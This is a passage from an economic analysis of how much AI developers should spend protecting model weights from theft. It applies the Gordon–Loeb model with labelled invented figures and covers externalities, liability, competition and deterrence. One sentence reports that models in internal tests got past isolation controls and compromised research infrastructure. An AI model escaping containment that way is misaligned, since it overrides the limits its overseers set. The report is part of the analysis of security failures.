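Gordon and Loeb assume a single threat, and argue that allowing for several would complicate the model without adding much insight. In a footnote they consider two independent threats, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 and a vulnerability of 0.1 to each. Adding the risks gives a 17% chance of loss, which is slightly higher than the true figure of 16.28% because a second breach causes no further loss.

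The correction can be large when the attackers differ in skill. Suppose the t of 0.3 in the invented example consists of a 0.2 chance of an attempt by criminals, who would succeed 70% of the time, and a 0.1 chance of an attempt by a foreign state, which would always succeed. The average v is still 0.8. Suppose also that spending $100 million would halve the criminals' chance of success, but halving the state's chance would cost $1 billion.

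With class I curves, the best total is about $425 million, close to the $390 million that the single-threat model gives. After that spending, however, 32% of attempts succeed overall, twice the 16% that the single-threat model predicts. The criminals succeed 13% of the time and the state 70%. A developer that relied on the average would set a sensible budget but badly overestimate how safe its weights were.

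### Costs outside the security budget

Gordon and Loeb measure z in money, but Brundage argues that security burdens an AI company mainly by slowing its work. Restricting access to the weights makes it harder for some employees to contribute, and preventing teams from sharing what they know leaves fewer people working on each research problem. Brundage considers a measure that slowed research or product development by 50% "simply untenable" for a company whose competitors are only months behind. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that decisions about containment and recovery after an attack are harder because stopping the machines wastes valuable computing time.

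The model can account for some of this. If every dollar of security spending also causes a dollar's worth of delay, the developer should stop spending when the last dollar reduces expected loss by two dollars. In the invented example with v = 0.8 and class I, it should spend $246 million on security, which brings the full cost, including delay, to $493 million. The 1/e ceiling applies to the full cost. An outsider who saw only the $246 million might wrongly conclude that the developer was forgoing a third of the spending that would pay for itself.

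However, delay does not always rise with spending. A rule that bans electronic devices from the office costs almost nothing to introduce but may still drive researchers to a competitor. Weights are easier than research ideas to protect without causing delay. RAND's 2024 study notes that most uses of a model don't require free access to the full weights, so the developer can put them behind interfaces that resist copying. Brundage adds that the files are large enough for limits on outgoing data to help, whereas an employee can pass on an algorithmic secret in a sentence or two. The evidence for a large slowdown is therefore weaker for weights than for AI security in general, although none of these works measures the slowdown.

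A related problem is that a developer's use of its own AI systems can change v. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. The chance of a breach is deployment divided by the sum of deployment and security spending, both in the model's units. If deployment is fixed, this is the class I curve with v = 1 and β = 1. If deployment doubles, security spending must double to keep the chance of a breach the same, and the loss from a breach also doubles.

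Choi's model concerns companies that deploy AI under weak internal controls, not theft from frontier developers in particular. But a developer that lets AI agents work across its internal systems faces a similar choice, and restricting what those agents can access may cost less than protecting the weights through a larger security budget.

### Losses too large for the model

Gordon and Loeb limit their model to losses below some very large amount. They write that it is "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets" or other cases in which a loss could be catastrophic. One reason is that risk neutrality becomes unrealistic for such losses, and another is that they are hard to estimate.

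Whether a $10 billion private loss is too large depends on the developer. Logarithmic utility, a common model of risk aversion, assumes that losing half of one's wealth is equally bad however rich one is. At v = 0.8 and under class I, a developer with this utility and $100 billion in wealth would spend about $402 million, slightly more than the risk-neutral $390 million. A developer worth $15 billion would spend about $512 million. Both amounts are well below the $883 million ceiling, so in this example even fairly strong risk aversion does not push spending above the bound.

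The exclusion of national assets is a more serious obstacle. Nevo describes frontier systems as strategic assets that the United States should be able to protect from the most capable states. If that is right, a government that used the 37% figure to decide how well to protect model weights would be using it for a purpose Gordon and Loeb expressly ruled out. Modeling the developer as more risk-averse would not fix this, because L would still leave out everyone else's losses.

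### What the bound can still do

The bound is still a useful check on ordinary, divisible security spending, such as more monitoring staff or more frequent testing, when a developer justifies that spending by its own losses. If the budget exceeds 37% of the private expected loss, the developer should be able to explain why, for example because some measures work only in combination or have large fixed costs. If it can't, either the budget is too high or the developer is counting losses that fall on other people.

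The bound can also be used to infer a developer's minimum expected loss from its spending. If a developer adds $500 million a year of this kind of spending and behaves as the model assumes, its own expected loss must be at least e times that, or about $1.36 billion a year. A board could compare that figure with the company's estimate of what a theft would cost.

For the largest projects, the simpler limit of vL is more reliable because it does not depend on the shape of the curve. In the invented example, vL is at most $3 billion a year, even if every attempt succeeds. The developer would therefore reject any programme that cost more than that per year, even one that made theft impossible.

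## How losses to society change the optimal amount

In the invented example, a programme that made theft impossible could be worth up to $3 billion a year to the developer, and up to $30 billion a year when everyone else's losses are included. An extension of the Gordon–Loeb model covers these outside losses. It appears in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, a 2015 report for the US Department of Homeland Security by Gordon, Loeb, William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou.

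### Adding the external loss

The extension keeps the breach function and changes only the loss. The developer's potential loss L becomes (1 + γ)L, where γ is the externality ratio. The social optimum is the value of z that minimises

z + S(z, v)(1 + γ)L

and, if any spending is worthwhile, it satisfies

−S′(z, v)(1 + γ)L = 1

At the developer's own optimum, the last dollar spent on security saves the developer one dollar and saves everyone together, including the developer, 1 + γ dollars. With γ = 9, that is ten dollars, so society gains if the developer spends more. Each additional dollar saves less than the one before, and spending reaches the social optimum when the last dollar saves everyone together one dollar, of which the developer saves ten cents.

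The ceiling rises in the same proportion, so for class I, class II and other log-convex breach functions, the social optimum is at most (1 + γ)vL/e. Once γ exceeds e − 1, or about 1.72, this ceiling is higher than vL, the limit on what the developer would spend to reduce only its own losses, though the social optimum itself may still be below vL.

In Gordon and colleagues' example, a firm that counts only its own losses would optimally spend $60,000 on security. If the external loss equals the private loss, the socially optimal amount is $126,274, so the firm spends 52.48% less than it should. These figures match class I with β = 1, α = 0.00001 and an expected private loss of $256,000. The percentage depends heavily on those values. With the same α and β but an expected private loss of $10 million, the shortfall would be about 32%. With an expected private loss of $100,000, it would be 100%,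 because the firm would spend nothing.

### Why the gap depends on the breach function

Under class I with β = 1, the social optimum is

z = [√(αvL(1 + γ)) − 1]/α

so spending grows roughly with the square root of 1 + γ. Under class II, a developer that already spends something should add a fixed amount:

ln(1 + γ)/(α|ln v|)

The difference comes from how quickly protection gets more expensive. Under class II, each dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, so a tenfold cut in the chance of a breach always costs the same. Under class I, each dollar removes a smaller proportion than the one before, so such a large cut is not worth paying for.

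The table applies both formulas to the invented example, with γ = 9, t = 0.3 and an α of 1 per $100 million.

| Vulnerability v | Class I, private optimum | Class I, social optimum | Class II, private optimum | Class II, social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $287 million | $1.12 billion | $338 million | $670 million |
| 0.8 | $390 million | $1.45 billion | $752 million | $1.78 billion |
| 0.9 | $420 million | $1.54 billion | $992 million | $3.18 billion |
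| 0.95 | $434 million | $1.59 billion | $740 million | $5.23 billion |
| 0.97 | $439 million | $1.61 billion | $0 | $7.16 billion |

At v = 0.8, the gap is a little over $1 billion under either class. The extra spending cuts an attacker's chance of success from 16% to 5% under class I and from 15% to 1.5% under class II. After paying for the security, society is better off by about $2.3 billion a year under class I and $3 billion under class II.

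At v = 0.97, counting losses to society raises the optimal class II budget from zero to about $7.2 billion, because the first dollar spent saves the developer only 89 cents but saves everyone together $8.86.

The social optimum is this large because the returns fall slowly. Each $100 million removes only 3% of the remaining risk, so it takes about $7.2 billion of spending to bring the saving from another dollar down from $8.86 to $1. That spending cuts an attacker's chance of success from 97% to 11%. It saves the developer only $2.6 billion, but it saves everyone else about $23 billion.

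Even a modest external loss can have a large effect near this threshold. If γ were 1 instead of 9, the class II budget at v = 0.97 would still rise from zero to $1.9 billion, or 65% of the expected external loss. This share can exceed 1/e because the bound applies to total spending rather than to the increase.

For class II, the developer stops spending when v passes about 0.966. Counting external losses raises this threshold to about 0.997, but society should still stop spending above it. These results apply a poorly tested formula to billions of dollars of spending, although recent work such as *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* still starts from the same two classes. A different kind of defence might cost much less than 72 rounds of the existing kind.

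### Estimating the external loss

The external loss should be a net figure. *Integrating Cyber Losses into the Standard Microeconomics of the Consumer and Firm* (Farrow) separates direct harm to third parties from effects that reach them through market prices. Theft of intellectual property can hurt the owner but help consumers, because new competitors enter the market.

Suppose that $4 billion of the developer's hypothetical $10 billion loss comes from price cuts forced by a rival with the stolen model. Customers gain that $4 billion, so the net external loss is $86 billion instead of $90 billion, and γ falls only slightly, from 9 to 8.6. If the external harm before subtracting the customers' gain were only $5 billion, γ would fall from 0.5 to 0.1.

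γ also depends on who legally bears a loss. Gordon and colleagues point out that if victims could trace their costs to the firm and hold it liable, those costs would become private. The social optimum would stay the same because the total loss would not change, but the developer's own optimum would move towards it.

The optimal budget changes by a much smaller percentage than the loss does. In the invented example, doubling the total loss from $100 billion to $200 billion would raise the social optimum at v = 0.8 by 44% under class I and 17% under class II, to about $2.1 billion in both cases. A rough estimate of the external loss can therefore give a usable budget, provided that the loss has a meaningful average.

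### Heavy tails

The $90 billion external loss is an average of very different outcomes. One thief might do little with the model, while another might use it to help make a biological weapon. If rare disasters account for much of the average, small changes in their assumed probability can greatly change the budget.

*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) defines a distribution as fat-tailed if the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. Pindyck compares two distributions for global warming that both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of 20°C or more is less than 0.005% under the thin-tailed distribution and 1.7% under the fat-tailed one. He knows of no data that could show which is right. Anyone estimating the harm from stolen weights has even less evidence, since no theft has been confirmed.

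His fat-tailed example, the Pareto distribution, shows what this could do to a security budget. Suppose that the chance of an external loss above x is

(1 + x/$45 billion)^(−a)

where a lower value of a means a fatter tail. (Both the $45 billion and the values of a are invented.) With a = 1.5, the average loss is $90 billion. Fewer than 1% of thefts cause more than $1 trillion of harm, but those thefts contribute 31% of the average.

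With a = 1.1, the median loss rises only from $26 billion to $40 billion, but the average rises to $450 billion. At a = 1 or below, the average is infinite. In that case no finite budget is optimal, because some chance of theft always remains, so the expected loss is infinite whatever the developer spends.

The harm from a theft can't be infinite, so one option is to cap it in the model. With a = 0.5 and a cap of $100 trillion, the average harm is about $4.2 trillion. Raising the cap to $1,000 trillion increases the average to $13.3 trillion. At v = 0.8, the higher cap increases the social optimum from $9.9 billion to $17.8 billion under the class I breach function, but only from $3.5 billion to $4 billion under class II. How much the cap matters therefore depends on the breach function, which is also uncertain.

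### Risk aversion

The calculations so far treat society as risk-neutral. Farrow describes expected utility, which allows for risk aversion, as a natural extension of the model when losses are large. Under risk aversion, a dollar matters more to people who have less, so very large losses count for more than their dollar value.

Suppose a society has $100 trillion of wealth and logarithmic utility (the figures are invented). A loss of $1 trillion counts as barely more than $1 trillion, a loss of $50 trillion as about $69 trillion, and a loss of $99 trillion as about $461 trillion. Losing everything counts as infinitely bad, so even a tiny chance of it would outweigh every other consideration.

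Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, finds the same difficulty in climate policy. People cannot estimate the probabilities of extreme disasters accurately from experience, and he shows that this uncertainty itself fattens the tail of the probability distribution. With standard utility functions, the expected benefit of prevention can then be infinite. To get a finite answer, Weitzman has to assume a value for avoiding the end of civilisation, analogous to the value governments put on preventing a death, and the results depend critically on that assumption.

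Pindyck objects that the value of an extra dollar to a ruined society may be very large but is not infinite. If that value has an upper limit, society's willingness to pay for prevention is finite even with a fat-tailed distribution. A thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, because it may make moderate harm more likely. In his example, the chance of at least 2°C of warming is 36% under the thin-tailed distribution and 23% under the fat-tailed one.

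Pindyck refutes the conclusion that society should spend almost everything it has on prevention, but choosing the limit still requires judgement. Weitzman's practical warning that a calculation may be badly wrong if it leaves out extreme outcomes also applies to model theft.

Risk aversion does not always increase spending on prevention. *Prevention and precaution* (Courbage, Rey and Treich) surveys research on measures that make a loss less likely but no smaller. A firm that buys such protection and is robbed anyway ends up poorer than if it had been robbed without buying any. Very cautious people may dislike making the worst outcome worse. For one simple type of utility function (quadratic), greater risk aversion raises spending only if the chance of a loss is below one half.

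Gordon and Loeb wrote in 2002 that optimal spending would rise with risk aversion. That claim is too general, but it is probably right for model weights if thefts are rare. In the invented example with v = 0.8, the yearly chance of a theft is 24% before any extra spending, well below one half.

### Setting a tolerated probability

Some external losses, such as deaths or a lost military advantage, have no agreed money value. Gordon and colleagues write that once national security is included, the costs of breaches in the private sector are "impossible to accurately measure". That is a serious problem for their own extension, which requires a figure for those losses.

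A government could instead set the highest yearly chance of theft it will tolerate and find the cheapest way to meet that limit. It would need to know t, v and the breach function, but not the size of the loss. The table shows the cost in the invented example with v = 0.8. The implied loss is the total loss from a theft, private and external, at which the same spending would be optimal for a risk-neutral society.

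| Tolerated yearly chance of theft | Cost, class I | Implied loss, class I | Cost, class II | Implied loss, class II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.3 billion | $240 billion | $1.4 billion | $45 billion |
| 0.1% | $23.9 billion | $24 trillion | $2.5 billion | $448 billion |

Choosing a limit therefore still puts a price on the harm, but it lets people check whether they accept that price. They may readily accept a limit of 0.1% if meeting it costs an extra $1 billion, but hesitate if it costs an extra $22 billion. A government that sets the limit without considering the cost could require spending that would prevent more harm if the money were used elsewhere.

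A regulator would also find it difficult to enforce such a limit by counting thefts, because a developer with a 5% yearly chance of theft would still have a 60% chance of going ten years without one. The regulator would have to examine the defences themselves, for example by hiring skilled attackers to test them. RAND's security levels are defined by the attackers a developer should be able to stop rather than by a probability of theft, but someone still has to decide which level is worth its cost.

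## The argument that AI developers underinvest in security

Underinvesting here means spending less than the social optimum, even if that amount is best for the developer's shareholders. In the invented example with v = 0.8, a developer that counts only its own losses underinvests by about $1 billion a year. Real developers underinvest only if they, too, ignore most of the losses to others.

The argument that they do has four premises:

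1. The theft of a leading model would cause large losses to people other than the developer.
2. The developer will not have to pay for those losses.
3. No other motive makes the developer spend as if the losses were its own.
4. More security would reduce the total harm.

### Losses to other people

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) estimates that a 1% yearly chance of a biological attack as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. This implies that one such attack would cost tens of trillions. The company estimates the chance of a catastrophe from a novel biological or chemical weapon at between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, and thezvi thinks even the top of that range is too low.

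Suppose that such a catastrophe would cost $20 trillion and that a stolen model would double its chance over the next ten years (both assumptions are invented). The expected external loss from the theft would then be $1 billion to $400 billion. With a private loss of $10 billion, γ would be between 0.1 and 40. The developer's own interest would be almost enough to motivate adequate security spending if γ were 0.1, but far from enough if it were 40.

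A theft also causes only the harm that would not have happened without it. In the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), thezvi considers the widely available model GLM 5.3 as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only. If that is right, stealing Mythos 5 would give a criminal little new capability. But Anthropic describes its unreleased Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and thezvi thinks its theft would be "extremely bad". The first premise is therefore strongest for the newest models, before anyone else has an equivalent.

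Encryption is a recent example. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened cryptographic systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). A state that obtained these discoveries could in theory read a great deal of data, including encrypted messages it had already collected. Faisal adds that a state might also make the same discoveries through its own research. In that case, a theft would make the harm happen sooner, which still matters while companies are replacing the vulnerable encryption.

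### Damages the developer cannot or will not pay

Full liability for the harm that followed a theft would close the gap. One obstacle is that a company can't pay more than it has, so liability beyond that amount does not deter it. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages it owes.

Suppose the developer in the invented example is worth $40 billion and is liable for the whole external loss. The theft itself costs the developer $10 billion, which leaves $30 billion to meet $90 billion of claims. The victims do not receive the other $60 billion. Shareholders are not normally liable for a company's debts, so they can lose at most $40 billion. A theft that did $1 trillion of damage would cost them no more than one that did $100 billion, so they have no financial reason to pay to prevent the additional $900 billion of damage.

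Bankruptcy also has a small effect in the other direction, because it makes security slightly cheaper for the owners. If a theft ruins the company, the money it spent on security would otherwise have gone to its creditors. When the yearly chance of theft is about 2%, as it is here after the developer has spent its optimal amount, a dollar of security costs the owners about 98 cents.

A much richer developer can still be judgment-proof in the worst cases. Suppose that nine thefts in ten cause $10 billion of external loss and the tenth causes $810 billion, so that the average is still $90 billion. A developer worth $500 billion could pay in full nine times out of ten. In the tenth case, it would have $490 billion left after its own loss, and $320 billion of claims would go unpaid. Its average payment would be $58 billion, compared with the average external loss of $90 billion. This estimate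 is optimistic because much of a technology company's value consists of expected future profits, which a disaster could wipe out just as the claims arrived.

The other obstacle is tracing the harm to the theft. A hospital attacked with a stolen model would have to learn that the theft had happened, show that the attackers used that model rather than a freely available one, and probably show that the developer had been careless. States rarely announce what they have stolen, and a thief can retrain a model until its output looks different. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, but it runs on Anthropic's own systems, and a thief would run the copy elsewhere.

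These difficulties compound each other. If there were a 50% chance that the theft became known, a 30% chance that victims could link the harm to the model and a 50% chance that a court found the developer careless (all invented figures), the developer would expect to pay 7.5% of the external loss, or $6.75 billion. Some losses would never reach a court. It is hard to see who would sue over a lost military advantage, or how a judge would put a dollar value on it.

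The table shows how each situation affects the developer's budget in the invented example, where t = 0.3, v = 0.8 and α = 1 per $100 million.

| Developer's situation | Average loss it bears from a theft | Optimal spending, class I | Optimal spending, class II |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $10 billion | $390 million | $752 million |
| Liable, but victims recover only 7.5% | $16.8 billion | $534 million | $983 million |
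| Fully liable, worth $40 billion | $40 billion | $880 million | $1.37 billion |
| Fully liable, worth $500 billion, rare disasters | $68 billion | $1.18 billion | $1.61 billion |
| Fully liable and able to pay everything | $100 billion | $1.45 billion | $1.78 billion |

Even a small chance of paying damages raises the security budget by about a third. The second premise can hold even if developers face some liability, as long as a substantial gap remains.

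### Reputation, customers and mission

Developers have their own reasons to fear spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic recruiting from the intelligence agencies. This is evidence that developers care about state attackers, but it does not show that they invest enough in security, because a company that counted only its own losses would also hire such people.

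Reputation does less to encourage security spending than it could because customers mostly can't tell good security from bad. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls that protect the company's model weights, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that a second employee must approve access. It withholds caveats on six of the ten and doesn't identify which six. The secrecy is reasonable, since the caveats would help attackers, but it also means that a developer that spent another $500 million on security would find it hard to prove this to a buyer. Customers won't pay extra for protection they can't verify, and many of them wouldn't suffer from a theft anyway.

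A government customer can inspect what it buys and refuse to sign without adequate protection. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes versions of its AI model, Claude, that run on secret and top-secret government networks and are restricted to people with security clearances. But the best of those versions was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the company's most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, ran on ordinary commercial clouds. A thief needs only one copy of the weights and will look for the least protected one, so securing the government's copy does little to protect the others.

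Some developers say they exist to make AI safe or to benefit humanity, and a company that means this will take some account of losses to others. Suppose the developer in the invented example values a dollar of other people's losses at ten cents. It would then act as if a theft cost it $19 billion, and at v = 0.8 it would spend $575 million under class I or $1.04 billion under class II. That would close 17% of the gap to the social optimum under class I and 28% under class II. To close the whole gap, the developer would have to value other people's losses as highly as its own.

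A developer's mission can also lead it to underinvest in security. A developer that believes the world is safer if it stays ahead will see a security measure that slows its research as harmful to everyone, and may sincerely conclude that it should skip the measure. In its August report, Anthropic argues that the benefits of its continued work at the frontier outweigh the risks. thezvi sees some merit in this argument but notes that the company cannot be objective about it.

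### Published safety policies and competition

A developer could turn its mission into a commitment by publishing a safety policy. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared such policies in 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 11 companies' policies covered the security of weights, compared with nine that set capability thresholds, the points at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Companies therefore widely agree that weights need protection, but they promise different things and can rewrite their policies.

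Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed specific required controls, which Anthropic later dropped as "overly rigid". Its roadmap shows how the remaining goals compete for staff. One goal was to prototype a research environment under extreme security, originally by May 15, 2026. In May, Anthropic moved the deadline to September 30 to work on broader improvements, which it judged would do more for safety. By October it considered the goal broadly achieved, although it had put most of the effort into measuring lost productivity and had given physical security less attention.

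Anthropic aims to finish a "strong majority" of the broader improvements by July 1, 2027. Anthropic says in the same document that AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The weights of a model that could do this would be far more attractive to steal, and they might exist before the company has finished the improvements. Anthropic publishes its goals and each change to them, which at least lets outsiders see when it falls behind.

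Competition is probably the strongest reason to accept the third premise. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, says the companies would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can see. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that such measures could slow model development. A developer that adopted them alone would then fall behind its rivals. It also couldn't be sure that a rival had kept a promise to do the same, because outsiders can't see a company's security.

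The 2025 policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all left room for weaker safeguards if competitors did not adopt comparable ones. OpenAI attached conditions, including that it would announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Such clauses make sense for each company, since its sacrifice achieves less when others don't join in, but they cannot remove the competitive pressure to weaken safeguards.

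OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, and the firms that host their models, to secure the systems they control. A company that would spend more on security if its rivals had to do the same would want such a rule. But the request is only weak evidence that OpenAI is such a company, because it might also want a rule that it already meets and that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

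Competition mostly pushes developers to spend too little on defences that slow research. It can occasionally push a developer to spend too much, if its defences merely divert thieves to a rival.

### How secure the leading developers are

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. As Faisal recounts it, two people familiar with the matter said both companies were at or just below SL3, a level not meant to stop skilled state hackers. Rosen told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully" at that level. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said their spending on cybersecurity did not match the risks they describe. She said they could do much more and the government should require it.

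Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the precise rating, because an outside reviewer can miss defences that a company keeps secret, though it can also miss weaknesses. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's story. But an earlier assessment, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, also put frontier companies at roughly SL3, and Anthropic's own documents support the main finding.

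In its August risk report, Anthropic says its current protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who use newly discovered software flaws. It says that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop them, and that it is investing heavily to be able to. Anthropic took a similar position in more detail in its February report. Its ASL-3 protections, which it applies to its most capable models, were meant to stop most criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not state programmes that specifically target the company, nor about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic wrote that defending against such attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

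The February report defines a sophisticated insider broadly, as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as syndicates, so Anthropic's stated aims fell somewhat short of it. This shortfall fits a rating of "just below" and does not depend on what RAND could see.

Security incidents are rougher evidence. In April 2026 contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them about two weeks' access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that they did not reach the weights and that the company contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it. OpenAI has disclosed that during internal tests its models, running with reduced safeguards, got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised part of its research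 infrastructure. In both incidents, controls that the developer had relied on failed, though neither was a theft of weights.

Protecting models may get harder, so a developer could spend more on security every year without becoming more secure. Anthropic's August report gives three reasons for the increasing difficulty: developers keep adding computing sites whose security varies, models improve faster than defences do, and stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison as the company makes distillation and anonymous use more difficult.

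### What a low rating proves

A developer underinvests in security only if improving it would save more than it costs. A low security level does not by itself prove this.

The hypothetical facility described earlier would cut v from 0.8 to 0.05 for about $3 billion a year, which is more than it would save the developer. It would save society as a whole $22.5 billion a year, so a developer that turned it down and kept security low would be underinvesting. But if working inside the facility delayed new models so much that the developer and its customers lost $25 billion a year, the facility would cost more than it saved, and the same low level of security would be the right choice for society.

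Whether AI developers underinvest in security depends on the cost of delay, about which there is little public evidence. Anthropic has run work in prototype isolated environments to measure the loss of productivity but has not published a figure in its roadmap. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it planned to move some systems that run trained models into isolated environments soon, which suggests that isolation reduces productivity less for running models than for research.

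Neuberger's comparison of stated risk with spending is closer to the right test of underinvestment than a security level is. It still needs numbers, and the accounts of the story don't include budgets. The mismatch also doesn't show that the companies are insincere about the risk. If most of the harm would fall on others, a developer can believe its own warnings and still have little commercial reason to spend more.

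Falling short of SL3 is stronger evidence of underinvestment than falling short of SL5, because SL3 doesn't require purpose-built facilities. In its 2024 study of weight security, RAND warned that avoiding significant gaps is highly challenging, but it also listed urgent priorities for developers and considered most of them feasible. If a developer still hasn't taken affordable measures of this kind two years later, the cost of SL5 doesn't justify the omission. A list of the measures each developer had declined to take, with their costs, would do far more than another rating to show whether developers underinvest.

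### Would more security make the race worse?

Some critics accept that developers could be more secure but doubt that this would reduce harm. One objection is that protecting a leading model from theft by rivals makes it more valuable to build that model first, which gives each developer more reason to hurry and cut back on safety testing. Patents raise the reward for inventing first in the same way.

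A simple contest can illustrate the size of this effect. If each developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total spent on the race, two equal rivals each spend a quarter of the value of the prize. Suppose, using invented figures, that winning is worth $100 billion, minus $10 billion if someone steals the winner's weights, and that better security cuts the chance of theft from 24% to 5%. The expected prize rises from $97.6 billion to $99.5 billion, and the two rivals together spend an extra $950 million on racing. If a theft would also cost everyone else $90 billion, the same security reduces their expected loss by $17.1 billion. Each extra dollar of racing would have to do $18 of harm to outsiders to cancel that benefit.

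This result depends on the private loss but not on the size of the prize. If a theft cost the winner $60 billion instead of $10 billion, because it wiped out most of the lead, $3 of harm per dollar spent on racing would be enough. That much harm is conceivable for a race that might end in a dangerous system. The objection is therefore strongest when a theft would hurt the developer most, which is also when the developer already has the most reason to protect itself.

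The contest model leaves out two effects that favour security. First, a theft moves the thief up to the leader's position, and close rivals have more reason to hurry than distant ones. A developer that could lose its lead overnight can't safely use three months of it for testing, whereas one with secure weights could, though it might not choose to. Second, the strict measures that Rosen describes would slow the developer that adopts them, so critics can't easily argue both that such security would cripple research and that it would speed up the race.

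### Would it concentrate power?

The other objection is that security keeps the most capable systems under the control of a few companies or the government that supervises them. Anthropic, for example, uses Model 2 internally and does not plan to release it, and outsiders know about it because the company chose to describe it. Stricter rules on what employees may see would also mean fewer people could object if a company's leaders misused such a model.

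Theft is a poor way to widen access to a model. The most likely thieves of a well-guarded model are states and criminal groups, which have no reason to share it with the public. If wide access would do more good than harm, the developer can publish the weights after testing the model, and a government can press it to do so. Theft takes that decision away from the people who could be held accountable for it.

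Security can also restrain a developer's own employees and leaders. When a second employee must approve access to the weights, no single engineer or executive can secretly copy them. Anthropic wants central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. How much such records restrain a company's leaders depends on who controls them. If only the leaders can read them, the records make it easier to watch employees but don't restrain the leaders.

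The better answer to the concentration objection is to let outsiders examine models without being able to copy them. Anthropic has committed to placing independent evaluators inside the company, with deeper access to models and internal information than outside reviewers usually get, and planned to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support this. Evaluators who could report publicly on a model like Model 2 would weaken the case for tolerating poor security. The objection would still largely hold if the company chose and paid the evaluators and could silence them.

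## Spending against attackers who respond: criminals and states

The budgets so far assume that the yearly chance of a serious attempt, t, stays at 0.3 whatever the developer spends. This assumption fits fires and floods better than theft, because a thief can study the defences before deciding whether to attack and can try again after failing. Strong security may therefore lower t as well as v, which would make it more valuable than the Gordon–Loeb model implies. Modest security may be worth less than the model implies, because a determined thief can make up for a lower chance of success by trying more often.

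### The deterrence threshold

Suppose a thief gains G from a successful theft, pays c for each attempt, and succeeds with probability s. Each attempt then brings in sG on average. A thief who cares only about money attacks if sG is greater than c, which means s is greater than c/G. The ratio c/G is the deterrence threshold, the chance of success below which an attack is not worth its cost.

The chance of success below which an attacker gives up can vary widely. In a hypothetical example, a criminal who values the weights at $50 million and pays $5 million per attempt gives up once the chance falls below 10%. A state that values them at $5 billion and pays $50 million per attempt gives up only below 1%, because each attempt costs ten times as much but the weights are worth a hundred times as much to it.

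In the invented example with v = 0.8 and an α of 1 per $100 million, cutting an attack's chance of success to 10% costs $700 million under class I and $932 million under class II. Cutting it to 1% costs $7.9 billion under class I and $1.96 billion under class II.

For criminals, t is the chance that a thief turns up and considers an attack. With t fixed, a class I developer spends $390 million a year on security and still expects to lose $490 million, a total of $880 million. If it spends $700 million instead, the criminal stays away and the developer loses nothing to theft. This cheaper option is missing from the fixed-t calculation, in which thieves keep attacking even when they expect to lose money.

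Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, add punishment and detection to the thief's calculation. They consider a thief who finds an unreported software flaw and uses it on one victim after another until someone discovers and patches it. The flaw is worth

(expected loot per theft − expected punishment) / chance that each use exposes the flaw

so a defender that doubles the chance of exposure halves the value of the flaw, even if it never catches the thief.

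This matters for states, which seldom fear arrest but want to keep their tools secret. Suppose the state's attempt relies on a tool worth $200 million in its other operations, and the developer's monitoring has a 50% chance of exposing the tool (both figures are invented). Each attempt then costs the state $150 million on average instead of $50 million, and its threshold rises from 1% to 3%. Under class I, the developer can reach 3% for $2.6 billion, $5.3 billion less than it would pay to reach 1%.

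Reusable tools can also make attacks cheaper. Schechter and Smith warn that a thief can spread the cost of a break-in over every organisation that uses the same software, so an organisation may not be safe even if breaking into it would cost more than its own assets are worth. If the criminal's $5 million buys a way into ten equally valuable targets, the cost per target is $500,000 and the threshold falls from 10% to 1%.

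AI may lower the cost of an attempt. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, argue that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. If AI halved the cost of each attempt, the state's threshold would fall to 0.5%. The developer would have to spend $15.9 billion under class I, or $2.27 billion under class II, to deter the state.

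### When the attacker can try again

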